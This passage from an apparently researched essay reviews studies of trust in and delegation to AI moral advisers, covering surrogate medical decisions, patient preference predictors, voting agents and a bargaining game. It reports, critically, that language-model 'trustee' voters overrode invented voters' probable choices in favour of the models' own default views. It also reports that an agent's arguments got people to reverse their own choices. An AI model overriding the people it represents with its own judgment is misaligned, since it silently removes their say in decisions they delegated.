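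The second study, with 1,030 people, replaced the side-effect dilemmas with choices about whom to help. In one, a woman could spend a week building houses for a charity or keep her lonely mother company after an operation. Only 22% favoured the utilitarian option in these dilemmas, and people again trusted the rule-based advisers more overall.

The table shows the standardised effects on trust that remained after Myers and Everett controlled for how much each person agreed with the advice. When planning the studies, they treated an effect of 0.3 as small to medium.

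| Effect on trust | Killing as a means, study 1 | Killing as a side effect, study 1 | Killing as a means, study 2 | Whom to help, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human adviser instead of AI | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Rule-based advice instead of utilitarian | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.11 | no reliable effect |
| Agreement with the advice | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.49 |

Trust depended most on whether people agreed with the advice. The remaining loss of trust from utilitarian advice was small, and in the second study it was larger for human advisers than for AI. People also tended to rate the AI advisers above the middle of the trust scale, so they trusted the machines less but did not reject them.

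People who agreed with a human adviser on one moral problem tended to expect to agree on a different one too, but agreeing with an AI didn't have this effect. The difference was small (0.10 in the first study and 0.19 in the second), but it suggests that people see good moral advice from a machine as partly luck. Agreeing with a user on one hard case may therefore do little to raise the user's confidence in an agent's advice on the next.

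### What people expect a machine to recommend

People generally believe that AI is rational, and they seem to expect it to be utilitarian as a result. In the second study, participants were less surprised by utilitarian advice from an AI than from a human, and the reverse was true for rule-based advice. They also trusted advice less when it surprised them.

The last two studies, with 189 and 377 people, tested this expectation in another way. People saw several advisers' answers without knowing which came from an AI, and then had to guess. In the larger study, an armed man tells James to kill a randomly chosen colleague, or else a bomb will kill the five others in the building. The researchers then changed a detail that shouldn't matter, replacing James with Julie, and one that might, raising the number of others from five to about 1,000. Four advisers said whether to kill the colleague:

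| Adviser | James, 5 others | Julie, 5 others | James, 1,000 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always utilitarian | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Never sacrifices anyone | No | No | No |
| Responds to the number of lives | No | No | Yes |
| Responds to an irrelevant detail | No | Yes | No |

Almost half the participants (48.5%) picked the always-utilitarian adviser as most likely to be an AI, and 38.2% picked the adviser who never sacrifices anyone as most likely to be human. Random guessing would give 25% for each.

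The type of adviser had a large effect on trust, accounting for 40% of the variation left after allowing for other factors (partial eta squared 0.40). People trusted the adviser who never sacrifices anyone the most and the one who responded to an irrelevant detail the least. They trusted the other two about equally.

The adviser whose advice depended on the number of lives is consistent, since its answers fit any k between 4 and 999. People agreed with its advice about as much as with the advice never to sacrifice anyone, but they trusted it clearly less than the adviser that always refused. An adviser's willingness to kill if enough lives would be saved seems to reduce trust, even among people who don't object to its particular recommendations.

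### Commitment and predictability

Psychologists have proposed two main explanations for this distrust. In *Inference of trustworthiness from intuitive moral judgments*, Everett, Pizarro and Crockett (2016) propose that people use moral judgments to choose whom to cooperate with. Someone who would never use another person as a means to an end seems a safer friend than someone who would do so whenever the benefits outweighed the harms. Pizarro said in a press release on Newswise that people want partners who will treat them with "unwavering loyalty and respect".

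Myers and Everett summarise the evidence for this view. People rated those who refused to push the man as more trustworthy and acted on that trust in an economic game. Utilitarians lost less trust if they said they had found the decision very difficult, presumably because this showed that they cared about the victim. People also preferred someone who respected others' wishes, even at the cost of breaking a moral norm, to someone who followed rules regardless of the harm. This suggests that people don't simply like rigid rules.

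The other explanation is that calculating agents are harder to predict. Knowing the rule is enough to predict what a rule-follower will do, but a utilitarian's decision also depends on how she estimates the consequences. Turpin, Walker and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The Search for Predictable Moral Partners* with 1,457 US residents and 81 members of a traditional society in Papua. People considered utilitarians both less predictable and less moral. According to the abstract of the 2021 paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *People want predictability in their moral partners* (2021), the preference for rule-followers disappeared when the researchers made the utilitarians' actions seem more predictable.

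The experiment with four advisers suggests that both explanations are partly right. People trusted an adviser that always recommended the sacrifice much less than one that never did, even though both were equally predictable, so predictability can't be the whole explanation. They trusted the adviser whose answer changed for no good reason least of all. Commitment alone doesn't explain this well, because that adviser refused the sacrifice in two of the three versions.

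If commitment matters, the agent's role should matter too. Myers and Everett review earlier research that found that people who put the greater good before those close to them seem like worse friends but better political leaders. In a study of 23,000 people in 22 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic, participants trusted leaders more if they wanted to send medicine wherever in the world it would do the most good, but less if they supported harmful measures for the greater good, such as mandatory tracing devices.

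An agent that acts for someone is closer to a friend than to a political leader. Its user may want a health ministry to count everyone's interests equally and still expect her own agent to put hers first. An agent that gives a stranger's interests the same weight as hers is not really acting for her. I think this is a better reason to be careful with utilitarian agents than a general dislike of calculation.

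Answers to moral dilemmas may not reliably predict how someone will behave, though. *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, a 2018 study, found that people who rejected a sacrifice seemed more trustworthy than those who accepted it, but were not actually more trustworthy. Distrust of those who accept a sacrifice may also depend on the dilemma. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) points out that earlier experiments had used only a limited set of dilemmas.

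### When people want a robot to intervene

Some experiments have found that people expect machines to sacrifice one person to save several. In a 2015 study by Bertram Malle and colleagues, a human repairman or a robot could do this by diverting a rail car. People blamed the robot less than the human for diverting the car and more for leaving it alone. But they still blamed both more for diverting it than for doing nothing.

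Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, summarise this study and later ones. Studies have repeatedly found, including in Japan, that people blame robots more than humans for not acting, but often blame the two similarly for acting. People blamed robots more for inaction than for action only when the robots looked like machines. They judged humanlike robots and AI without a body much as they judged humans.

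Starr and colleagues then tested how an assistant's advice affects people's trust in it. In their scenario, a mine train with four people aboard has lost its brakes, and a repairman asks a human or robot assistant whether to divert it onto a rail where it will kill one miner. On a scale from 0 to 7, average trust was 4.66 in assistants who recommended diverting the train and 3.92 in those who advised against it. Robots that advised against it were trusted least, at 3.58, compared with 4.25 for humans who gave the same advice. People trusted humans and robots about equally when they recommended diverting the train.

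Of the participants who read about a robot, 39% rejected the idea of blaming one, and the researchers excluded them from these results. The results therefore describe people who are willing to treat a robot as responsible for its advice.

The preference for utilitarian advice in the mine doesn't really conflict with Myers and Everett's findings. Diverting the train kills the miner as a side effect, and in their side-effect dilemmas people also trusted the utilitarian adviser more before the researchers adjusted for agreement. In Young and Monroe's 2019 experiment, which put a self-driving car in a dilemma like the switch case, people also trusted a driver more if it made the sacrifice, whether the driver was a human or an AI. They trusted human drivers more overall. People therefore more strongly distrust agents that would use a person as a means, and few delegated decisions involve doing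 so.

People may even prefer a machine when somebody else has already settled the moral question. In *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026) examined the job of upholding agreed rules, for example by checking that a company's suppliers don't use forced labour. Across five studies, people rated AI above humans in this role because they were less likely to suspect it of ulterior motives.

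### A car for other people to buy

A passenger has more reason than an observer to care how a self-driving car resolves a dilemma, because the car may sacrifice her. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), an early version of a 2016 paper by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, asked people about a car that could kill its passengers to save a larger number of pedestrians. People generally approved of the sacrifice. Approval fell when they imagined a family member in the car with them, but stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

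Respondents rated how likely they would be to buy a car that minimised deaths and one that protected its passengers even if this killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. They praised the first kind and welcomed it on the road but were much less keen to buy it. This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all cars minimise deaths, but each owner is safer still if only her own car puts her first.

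People were more willing to accept a law that required algorithms to minimise deaths than one that required human drivers to do so. But according to *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018), the respondents in the 2016 paper didn't approve of laws that require self-sacrifice, and such laws would have made them less willing to buy a self-driving car.

That reluctance could cause more deaths than the law prevents. Suppose human drivers in a city cause 100 deaths a year, and self-driving cars would prevent 80% of them. If half of all driving becomes automated, deaths fall to 60. Now suppose a law on self-sacrifice saves one more life a year but reduces the automated share to 30%. Deaths then fall only to 75, which is 15 more a year than without the law. The real numbers are unknown, and people might buy the cars anyway if they were cheap and safe. Still, crashes that force a choice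 between passengers and pedestrians are so rare that even a small effect on sales could matter more than how the car resolves them.

### Taking advice from a less trusted source

People can trust a machine's moral advice less than a human's and still follow it. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday dilemmas between self-interest and helping others, which are closer to what people might ask an AI about than trolley problems are. All the advice came from a language model, but the researchers told some people that a human philosopher had written it. People rated the philosopher as more trustworthy, yet the advice changed their judgments just as much when they thought it came from AI.

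In a second study, people first used a real language model that the researchers had set up to give either sensible or inappropriate advice. The quality of this early advice did not affect how much the model's later advice persuaded them. In a third study, the model gave good reasons for its recommendation, no reasons or absurd ones. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, but absurd ones seemed to make the advice less persuasive.

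Landes and colleagues conclude that people judge each response separately and accept it if it seems good enough. This protects them somewhat against ridiculous advice, but very little against wrong advice that sounds plausible. Even a user with a low opinion of her agent's moral judgment may accept a recommendation that seems good enough, so her low opinion is a weak safeguard.

### Handing over a real donation

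People who follow advice still make the final decision themselves. In *Artificial Intelligence in Human Domains*, a dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Hüholt (2026) tested whether people would give up that decision too. In two experiments with 5,639 participants, people chose between giving $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net for one child and giving $7 to Helen Keller International for vitamin A supplements for seven children. The first option was preselected, so participants had to switch actively to help more children, as in the trolley case.

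Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to another participant and others to an AI. Those who delegated would not learn which charity received the money. When the donation was real, the researchers paid it for one participant in ten.

| Share who delegated | To another participant | To an AI |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 800 people, mostly students | 6.8% | 17.0% |
| Second experiment, US and German samples | 18.3% | 27.8% |
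| Second experiment, real donation | 15.9% | 29.7% |
| Second experiment, hypothetical donation | 20.7% | 25.9% |

More people delegated to the AI in every comparison. Making the donation real increased delegation to the AI and reduced delegation to a person. In the first experiment, some participants had to decide which of two donations to destroy instead of which to make, but this had no reliable effect.

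These results seem to contradict the lower trust in AI advisers, possibly because the studies compared AI with different kinds of people. Myers and Everett's human advisers were experts with extensive training, and Landes and colleagues' adviser was a philosopher. Hüholt's participants could delegate only to a stranger who knew no more than they did. People may prefer an AI to a stranger and still prefer an expert to both. Most of Hüholt's participants also kept the decision themselves, including about 70% of those who could give a real donation decision to the AI.

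Hüholt argues that delegating to an AI is an easy way to escape responsibility. On a five-point scale, people who could have delegated to the AI but decided for themselves rated their responsibility at 4.13 on average, while those who delegated rated it at 3.13. The difference was smaller when the delegate was a human (3.97 compared with 3.21). People who want less responsibility may be more likely to delegate, so these figures don't prove that delegating made people feel less responsible. People who found the decision very difficult were also more likely to delegate than those who found it very easy (41% compared with 17% in the second experiment), which suggests that people didn't delegate just because they were indifferent.

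The reasons people gave were more favorable to the AI. In the first experiment, 44% of the 68 people who delegated to it wrote that it would make a better decision, and 19% wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Of the 27 who delegated to a person, 4% wrote that the person would make a better decision, and 44% that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Yet participants knew nothing about how the AI decided. It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves, so it imitated those choices and had no special expertise in charities.

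Participants may have raised their opinion of AI to excuse themselves. When they could delegate a real donation to an AI, they rated AI's ability to make such decisions at 2.81 out of 5, compared with 2.63 when the donation was hypothetical. When they could delegate only to a person, the rating was 2.47 in both cases. The researchers assigned people to these situations at random, so the situation probably caused the difference. The motive is Hüholt's interpretation, and it rests on a difference of less than 0.2 points.

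### Who asks for an explanation

An explanation could help a user notice that her agent has no special insight, but only if she reads it. Hüholt studied this in two other experiments, with 393 and 492 people. Participants first chose how a self-driving car should crash, with either people's lives or only property at risk. They then saw an AI's decision and could open an explanation at no cost.

Between 85% and 88% of participants opened the explanation, whether lives or property were at stake. Fewer people would probably do so in ordinary life, because participants had to wait 90 seconds whether or not they read anything. The experiments recorded whether people wanted an explanation, but not what kind they preferred.

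In the second experiment, people asked for an explanation less often when the AI had made the same choice as they had. When only property was at risk, the share fell from 91% after a disagreement to 79% after an agreement. When lives were at risk, it fell only from 87% to 85%.

Motives also predicted who would open the AI's explanation. Each additional point on a seven-point scale for wanting an accurate understanding roughly tripled the odds. Each additional point for wanting to defend one's own judgment cut the odds by more than half if the AI had disagreed. The desire to defend one's judgment was stronger when lives were at stake. A person who feels strongly about a moral decision may therefore avoid the explanation most likely to challenge her. Landes and colleagues' results suggest that even if she reads it, good reasons won't persuade her more than a recommendation without reasons would.

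An agent that handles donations could instead ask its user whether she wants to help as many children as possible or support causes close to home, and then search for a charity that fits. She would make the moral choice and the agent would apply it, which is closer to the role in which Nyilasy and colleagues found that people prefer AI to humans.

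## Patients and voters: following a person's wishes or serving their interests

An agent that handles donations can ask its user which causes she cares about, but a patient in a coma can't answer, and a politician can't consult every voter before every vote. Medicine and politics had rules for deciding on someone else's behalf long before AI, and researchers are now applying those rules to language models.

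### Substituted judgment and best interests

Funer and Hempeler (2026) report in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* that between a quarter and a third of adults in hospital lack the capacity to decide when a key medical decision comes up. They describe a widely accepted order of steps for these cases. Doctors and relatives should first look for wishes the patient has already expressed, ideally in an advance directive, a document stating what treatment she would want. If she left nothing that fits the situation, they use substituted judgment, which means deciding as she would have, based on her values, earlier choices and remarks. If nobody knows anything about her values, or she never had the capacity to decide, they choose what is in her best interests, judged by what a reasonable person would want in her situation.

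Substituted judgment is close to mirroring, and the best-interests standard is a way of serving interests. In medicine, decision-makers turn to best interests only when they can't find out what the patient would want.

Substituted judgment can also involve correcting a patient's choices. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, consider a patient whose morbid fear of needles kept her from consenting to drugs given through a drip. They would not refuse the drugs on her behalf, because they want to follow her deeper values rather than every choice she would actually make. This raises the problem of preference purification, since somebody has to decide which of her reactions express her values and which interfere with them.

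Officially, a patient's wishes come before her best interests, but families don't always follow that order. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a survey in which US physicians largely agreed that wishes should come first. It also cites a study of surrogates, the relatives or friends who decide for a patient, in which 78% focused more on the patient's well-being than on her preferences.

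### How often relatives are right

Surrogates who try to follow a patient's wishes often get them wrong. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, summarise 16 studies in which patients said what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and surrogates guessed their answers. Across 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates guessed correctly about 68% of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patients did no better than next of kin, and discussing the patient's preferences beforehand didn't improve accuracy.

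The evidence on dementia is more mixed. In a review by Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024), *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, surrogates' accuracy in predicting patients' wishes ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. Some studies found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's wishes predicted them better.

High accuracy can also be misleading. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, 200 patients said whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke, and surrogates predicted 96% of their answers correctly. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so always guessing yes would have been right 97.5% of the time. Surrogates identified one of the five patients who would have refused it.

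A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Both patients and surrogates said yes 97.5% of the time, so chance alone would produce agreement in 0.975² + 0.025², or about 95.1% of cases. Kappa is then

(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18,

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Some errors come from the surrogate's own preferences. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but couldn't entirely put their own aside. Even an accurate memory of what a patient said may be out of date. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways.

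### From population surveys to a patient's emails

Shalowitz and colleagues tested whether a simple rule could predict patients' wishes as well as surrogates do. The rule predicts that a patient wants life-saving treatment if she has at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate, because surveys suggest that most Americans feel this way. On a set of fairly easy scenarios, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%, although the rule used no information about the individual patient.

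In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this idea into a formal proposal, the Patient Preference Predictor. A large survey would record people's backgrounds, values and treatment preferences, and a statistical model would use the responses to estimate what a particular patient would probably want. They suggested that the estimate could inform the discussion between doctors and surrogates, serve as a default unless the surrogate objects, or serve as a default that only compelling evidence about the patient's values could override.

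*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version built with machine learning. The researchers used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. Their models were right up to 70.6% of the time and were more accurate than the people's partners.

Critics of the original predictor objected that it treats a patient as a member of a group. In response, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model on what the patient herself has written. They describe a woman of 26 whose heart stopped, leaving her brain badly damaged by lack of oxygen. Six months later, doctors diagnose a persistent vegetative state. She left no advance directive, and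 her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. Most young women like her might not want this, but her own writing might suggest that she would.

The developers would fine-tune an ordinary language model, which means training it further on a smaller set of texts. These could include S's emails, medical records, social media posts and questionnaire answers. Family and doctors could then ask the model what treatment she would want, how strongly she would want it, and how much say she would want her family to have.

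### Does the model find her views or supply its own?

Marchegiani (2026) argues in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* that the personalised predictor faces a dilemma. If S once wrote about tube feeding, her family should read what she wrote, with its date and context, because fine-tuning discards both. If she never wrote anything relevant, the model will still answer, using patterns from its general training. It may answer in her style, which makes a guess about the average person sound like her.

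This leaves out the cases in between, where no single piece of evidence settles the question but many pieces together suggest an answer. In Ellis and Huang's experiment, none of a person's past lottery choices showed what they would choose next, but together the choices improved Claude's predictions. Such evidence seems to help most when it resembles the decision at hand, so S's earlier medical choices might help a lot and her holiday emails very little.

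Marchegiani proposes a search tool instead. It would find relevant statements in the patient's words, show when and to whom she made them, and sort them by whether they support or oppose the treatment. Earp and colleagues similarly imagine a predictor that cites an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to live unable to communicate. His family could check the email, but they couldn't be sure that the model had based its prediction on it.

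In an earlier commentary, Starke and Ralf Jox, who later helped build the Swiss predictor, raised a related worry that even a fine-tuned model might fall back on the views most common in its original training data. In their 2026 reply, Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem, because developers can control how strongly the personal data affects the model and test the result. Testing can show how often a model falls back on those common views, but S's parents can't learn from it whether the answer they are reading is one of those cases.

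Testing the predictions is also difficult, because nobody can ask the patient whether they were right. Even if she recovers, her views may have changed. Researchers can ask healthy people about hypothetical illnesses and compare their answers with the predictions, but people may choose differently when the illness is real, just as they do when real money is at stake.

Earp and colleagues are optimistic about accuracy partly because of an experiment with 1,052 people. Models given the transcript of a two-hour interview with each person reproduced that person's survey answers about 85% as well as the person did two weeks later. Earp and colleagues suggest that accuracy of around 85% on medical questions would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the experiment's 85% is relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a model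 at that level gets 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, of the answers right, which is the same as the surrogates' average.

### Why a stated wish outranks a prediction

Funer and Hempeler would rank even a predictor that was almost always right below an advance directive. They draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argued that a directive is evidence of what a patient wants and also a decision she makes, much like signing a contract. A prediction can be accurate even if she has decided nothing. Funer and Hempeler therefore want developers to put at least as much effort into helping people think through and record their wishes as into predicting them.

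Earp and colleagues reply that decades of campaigns for advance directives have had limited success, and that a review found no evidence that such planning influences decisions at the end of life. Part of the problem may be that hospitals don't act on what patients tell them. *End-of-life decision-making in very old critically ill patients* cites a study in which the care orders in patients' records matched their expressed wishes in only 30.2% of cases. A better predictor would do little for the rest, because they had already said what they wanted.

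In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the idea of a patient preference predictor, but they thought that surrogates should determine how treatment decisions are made. Some worried that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care. The other five wouldn't use a predictor because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than her wishes.

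Even an optional prediction may be hard to ignore. A daughter who disagrees with it may feel that she has to disprove a prediction supposedly based on her mother's whole life. Earp and colleagues would have the model report how uncertain its prediction is and leave the decision with people. They also think disagreement can be useful, since it may lead a relative to notice that she is following her own wishes rather than the patient's.

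### Training a proxy in five rounds

In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, Sim, Quek and colleagues (2026) asked 15 people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, to train an AI agent called ACPAgent to make resuscitation decisions for them. Each person entered what mattered to them in daily life, their goals for medical care, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to having only weeks to live. In each one, they made their own choice, saw what the agent recommended and told it what it had got wrong. The agent, which ran on GPT-4o, used their latest answers in the next scenario.

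Participants agreed with the agent in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%). In nine of these, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen and the person then accepted its reasoning, so it matched people's first choices in only 56 cases (75%). A rule that gave everyone the group's most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53. That rule relies on knowing the group's answers in advance, but the comparison suggests that the agent learned little about how each person differed from the group.

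The nine reversals are hard to interpret. The agent may have helped people make better decisions by reminding them of values they had overlooked, and one participant said it gave her words for what she was feeling. Or people may have accepted a fluent argument that they would have rejected the next day. Sim and colleagues didn't test whether the changes lasted. In a real emergency, the patient would be unconscious, and nobody would know that her own first choice had been different.

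An agent also needs to know the reasons for a person's choices. One woman accepted resuscitation in most scenarios, although she thought it rarely worked, because she wanted her children to feel that they had tried. An agent that considered only her medical prospects and comfort would have refused it.

Participants imagined several jobs for such an agent, including helping them clarify their values, rehearsing hard situations and acting as their legal proxy. One trusted it more than relatives who would want her to live no matter what. Others wanted a doctor or family member to approve anything it decided. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that reminds doctors and family what the patient said and why, but doesn't make the final decision. Such an advocate would have little legal force in Singapore, where doctors deciding about resuscitation must consider the patient's best interests and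 don't have to follow even a human proxy's instructions.

### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have a similar debate about elected representatives. A delegate votes as the people she represents would, while a trustee votes for what she judges best, even if they disagree. The British politician Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment".

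Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models in these roles. They had GPT-4o write detailed biographies of 100 fictional Americans, then asked four models to vote on 15 policies on their behalf. Experts broadly agree on five of the policies, such as vaccination and cutting carbon emissions. The other ten, such as immigration and universal healthcare, are contested. The researchers also worded each policy the opposite way to check whether the wording affected the votes.

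As delegates, the models predicted how each person would vote. As trustees, they scored how good each result would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in the short term and the long term. A formula then combined the scores:

U(yes) = α × short-term score + (1 − α) × long-term score

The same formula gives the total for a no vote, and the trustee votes for whichever option has the higher total. The weight α runs from 0 (only the long term counts) to 1 (only the short term counts).

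One of the invented voters, Maria, is a Republican manager who cares for her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and no such policy at 75 and 50. If α is 0.2, the totals are

U(yes) = 0.2 × 55 + 0.8 × 70 = 67

U(no) = 0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 50 = 55

and the trustee votes yes. If α is 0.8, the totals are 58 and 70, and it votes no. Her vote switches at 0.5. As a delegate, Claude predicted that Maria would vote no, because she believes in limited government.

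Fulay and colleagues used a second method, in which the model scored six five-year periods and the formula gave later periods less weight.

The weights don't explain every disagreement between delegate and trustee. Another invented Republican, Margaret, is in poor health and supports her daughter and grandchildren. For her, GPT-4o gave a government pension for everyone over 65 scores of 85 and 90, and no pension scores of 50 and 40. The trustee therefore votes yes whatever the value of α, although the delegate predicted a no because Margaret believes in self-reliance. The scores measured how much she would benefit and took little account of her view of what government should do, but she could vote against her own financial interest because of that view without making a mistake.

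### Towards the experts or towards the model

Fulay and colleagues also recorded each model's answer on every policy when it wasn't representing a voter, and called this answer the model's default. On contested policies, the trustees that gave most weight to the long term voted in line with the default much more often than the delegates did.

| Model | Delegate votes that match the model's default | Long-term trustee votes that match it |
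|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

The defaults leaned liberal. Averaged over the four models, support for more immigration rose from 59% among delegates to 92% among trustees. With the opposite wording, opposition to limiting immigration rose from about 70% to about 88%, so the shift wasn't just a tendency to say yes. GPT-4o mini did tend to say yes on some subjects. As a trustee, it voted for higher tariffs on behalf of 97% of the voters and for low tariffs on behalf of all of them.

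The change varied greatly between groups of voters. On contested policies, the share of Republicans' votes that matched the default rose from 19% with delegates to 62% with trustees, while the share for Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. The share also changed more for voters with incomes under $50,000 than for those with incomes over $100,000.

On policies where experts agree, models mostly voted with the experts more often as trustees than as delegates. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republicans' agreement with the experts across these policies rose from 68% to 87%. GPT-4o mini was again an exception, agreeing with the experts slightly less often as a trustee.

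Fulay and colleagues present this as a trade-off, in which trustees make better-informed decisions on settled questions but more biased ones on contested questions. But the models' defaults agreed with the experts on nearly all the settled policies, so a trustee that moved every vote towards its default would have produced both results. To find out whether trustees follow the evidence, researchers would need to test a model on questions where its default is wrong and see which way its votes move.

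No real voters took part, so the experiment can't show whether the delegates predicted votes correctly or whether the trustees' votes would have made anyone better off. The models are also several generations old. Newer ones may have weaker political leanings or be better at keeping them out of their estimates. Greater capability alone may not achieve this, since each company's larger model showed a bigger gap between delegate and trustee on contested policies than its smaller one did.

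### When the person can't object or never finds out

A trustee of this kind skips most of the steps medicine requires. Doctors consider best interests only after they have failed to learn what the patient wants. Maria and Margaret are competent adults with clear opinions, and the trustee overrides them. A doctor who overruled a competent patient to raise her welfare score would violate her right to decide. An agent that follows medicine's order would first ask its user, then look for what she has already said about the matter, then infer her wishes from similar choices, and judge her interests only if all of that fails.

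When a patient has lost capacity and can't object, her relatives and doctors usually can, because they know that a decision is coming and can ask what supports it. A voter can object for herself but may never learn that she has a reason to. Suppose an agent answers public consultations for her on hundreds of local issues and gives its own view instead of hers on 20 of them. She will notice only if she reads the answers, and she delegated the task to avoid that work.

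A wrong prediction about S affects her and her family, but errors in votes add up when many agents share a model, because the agents all lean the same way. Suppose 45% of voters favour a measure, the rest oppose it, and everyone votes through the same trustee, which supports the measure by default. If the trustee switches a fifth of the opponents' votes to yes, the measure gets 45 + 11 = 56% of the vote and passes even though most voters oppose it.

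Developers could catch many of these cases with the method Fulay and colleagues used to find them. Before it votes, an agent could work out what its user would probably choose, what it considers best for her, and the default answer it would give with no user in mind. If its view of her interests matches its default but contradicts her probable choice, it should ask her. It should also get her answer before giving its own. In Singapore, when the agent recommended the opposite of what people had already chosen, they still accepted its recommendation in nine of 19 cases.

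For patients, the check has to happen while they can still answer. Earp and colleagues discuss other researchers' suggestion that a predictor could draft an advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve. If S had done this at 25, she could have crossed out any view that came from the model rather than from her, and her family would have had her own decision to follow.

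## Bargaining and data analysis: how much control people keep and what they notice

An agent that asks for a person's view before it acts leaves the decision with her. People value that control, sometimes enough to give up a better result for it. But they can keep formal control and still accept nearly everything the agent suggests.

### Algorithm aversion

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had seen an algorithm make forecasting errors became reluctant to use it, even when it still outperformed human forecasters. They called this algorithm aversion. It is a mistake for anyone who only wants accurate forecasts. If an algorithm is right 80% of the time and its user 70%, she will be wrong more often if she switches to her own judgment after seeing it fail. In 2018 the same researchers reported a partial remedy. People were more willing to use an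 imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

Many researchers took these and similar findings as proof that people reject a decision simply because a machine made it. *Beyond algorithm aversion* (Schaap and Bosse, 2025) describes why more recent work disputes this. Some of the earlier studies told people little about how accurate the algorithm was, or told them more about the human expert, which favoured the human. People often rely on algorithms when they haven't seen them fail, when they expect better results, or when they keep some control. People who say they prefer human advice aren't reliably more likely to use it.

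### Trading chips with an adviser, a coach or a stand-in

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) tested how much control people wanted over an AI in a bargaining game, and how much that control reduced their gains. The 243 participants played in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours and privately knew how much each colour was worth to them, which differed between players. On every turn, one player proposed an exchange, such as seven red chips for three green ones, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, a random draw decided who got the trade. The game ended after nine turns, and players earned the increase in the value of their chips.

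Suppose a red chip is worth 30 cents to Ann and 60 cents to Ben, and a green chip is worth 80 cents to Ann and 40 cents to Ben. If Ann swaps one red chip for one of Ben's green ones, she gains 50 cents and he gains 20. If she gives him six red chips for five green ones, she gains $2.20 and he gains $1.60. With only nine turns, people who make only small swaps miss much of the possible gain. In an earlier experiment with the same game, people without AI tended to trade cautiously, often one chip for one chip because that seemed fair. They achieved 53.7% of the largest total gain possible.

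Each group played three games in random order, with a different kind of help in each. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The stand-in made the move itself, and the player could read its reasons but not veto the move. All three used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players decided on each turn whether to use the AI. In simulations, groups made up only of these agents achieved 59.5% of the possible gain.

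| Kind of help | Players who used it for at least one proposal | Change in the group's share of the possible gain | Players who would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 72% | +0.6 points | 44% |
| Coach | 62% | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Stand-in | 65% | +8.4 points | 19% |

The remaining 21% would have chosen no AI. Groups earned most with the stand-in, but more than twice as many people preferred the adviser.

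The evidence for the stand-in's advantage is only suggestive. Its gain is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after correcting for the three kinds of help tested (p = 0.10). The gain is also measured against players in the earlier experiment, because everyone in the new one had access to AI. Groups with the stand-in did better than simulated groups made up entirely of agents (about 62% against 59.5%), even though people proposed more than half of the accepted trades themselves. Either people and agents complement each other in this game, or some of the gain was luck.

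### Where the extra money came from

Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to what they call a human filter. Players who had an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to cautious trades, while the stand-in's offers reached the other players unchanged. In games with the adviser, accepted trades that began with AI help produced an average joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that people proposed alone, so ignoring the adviser cost money.

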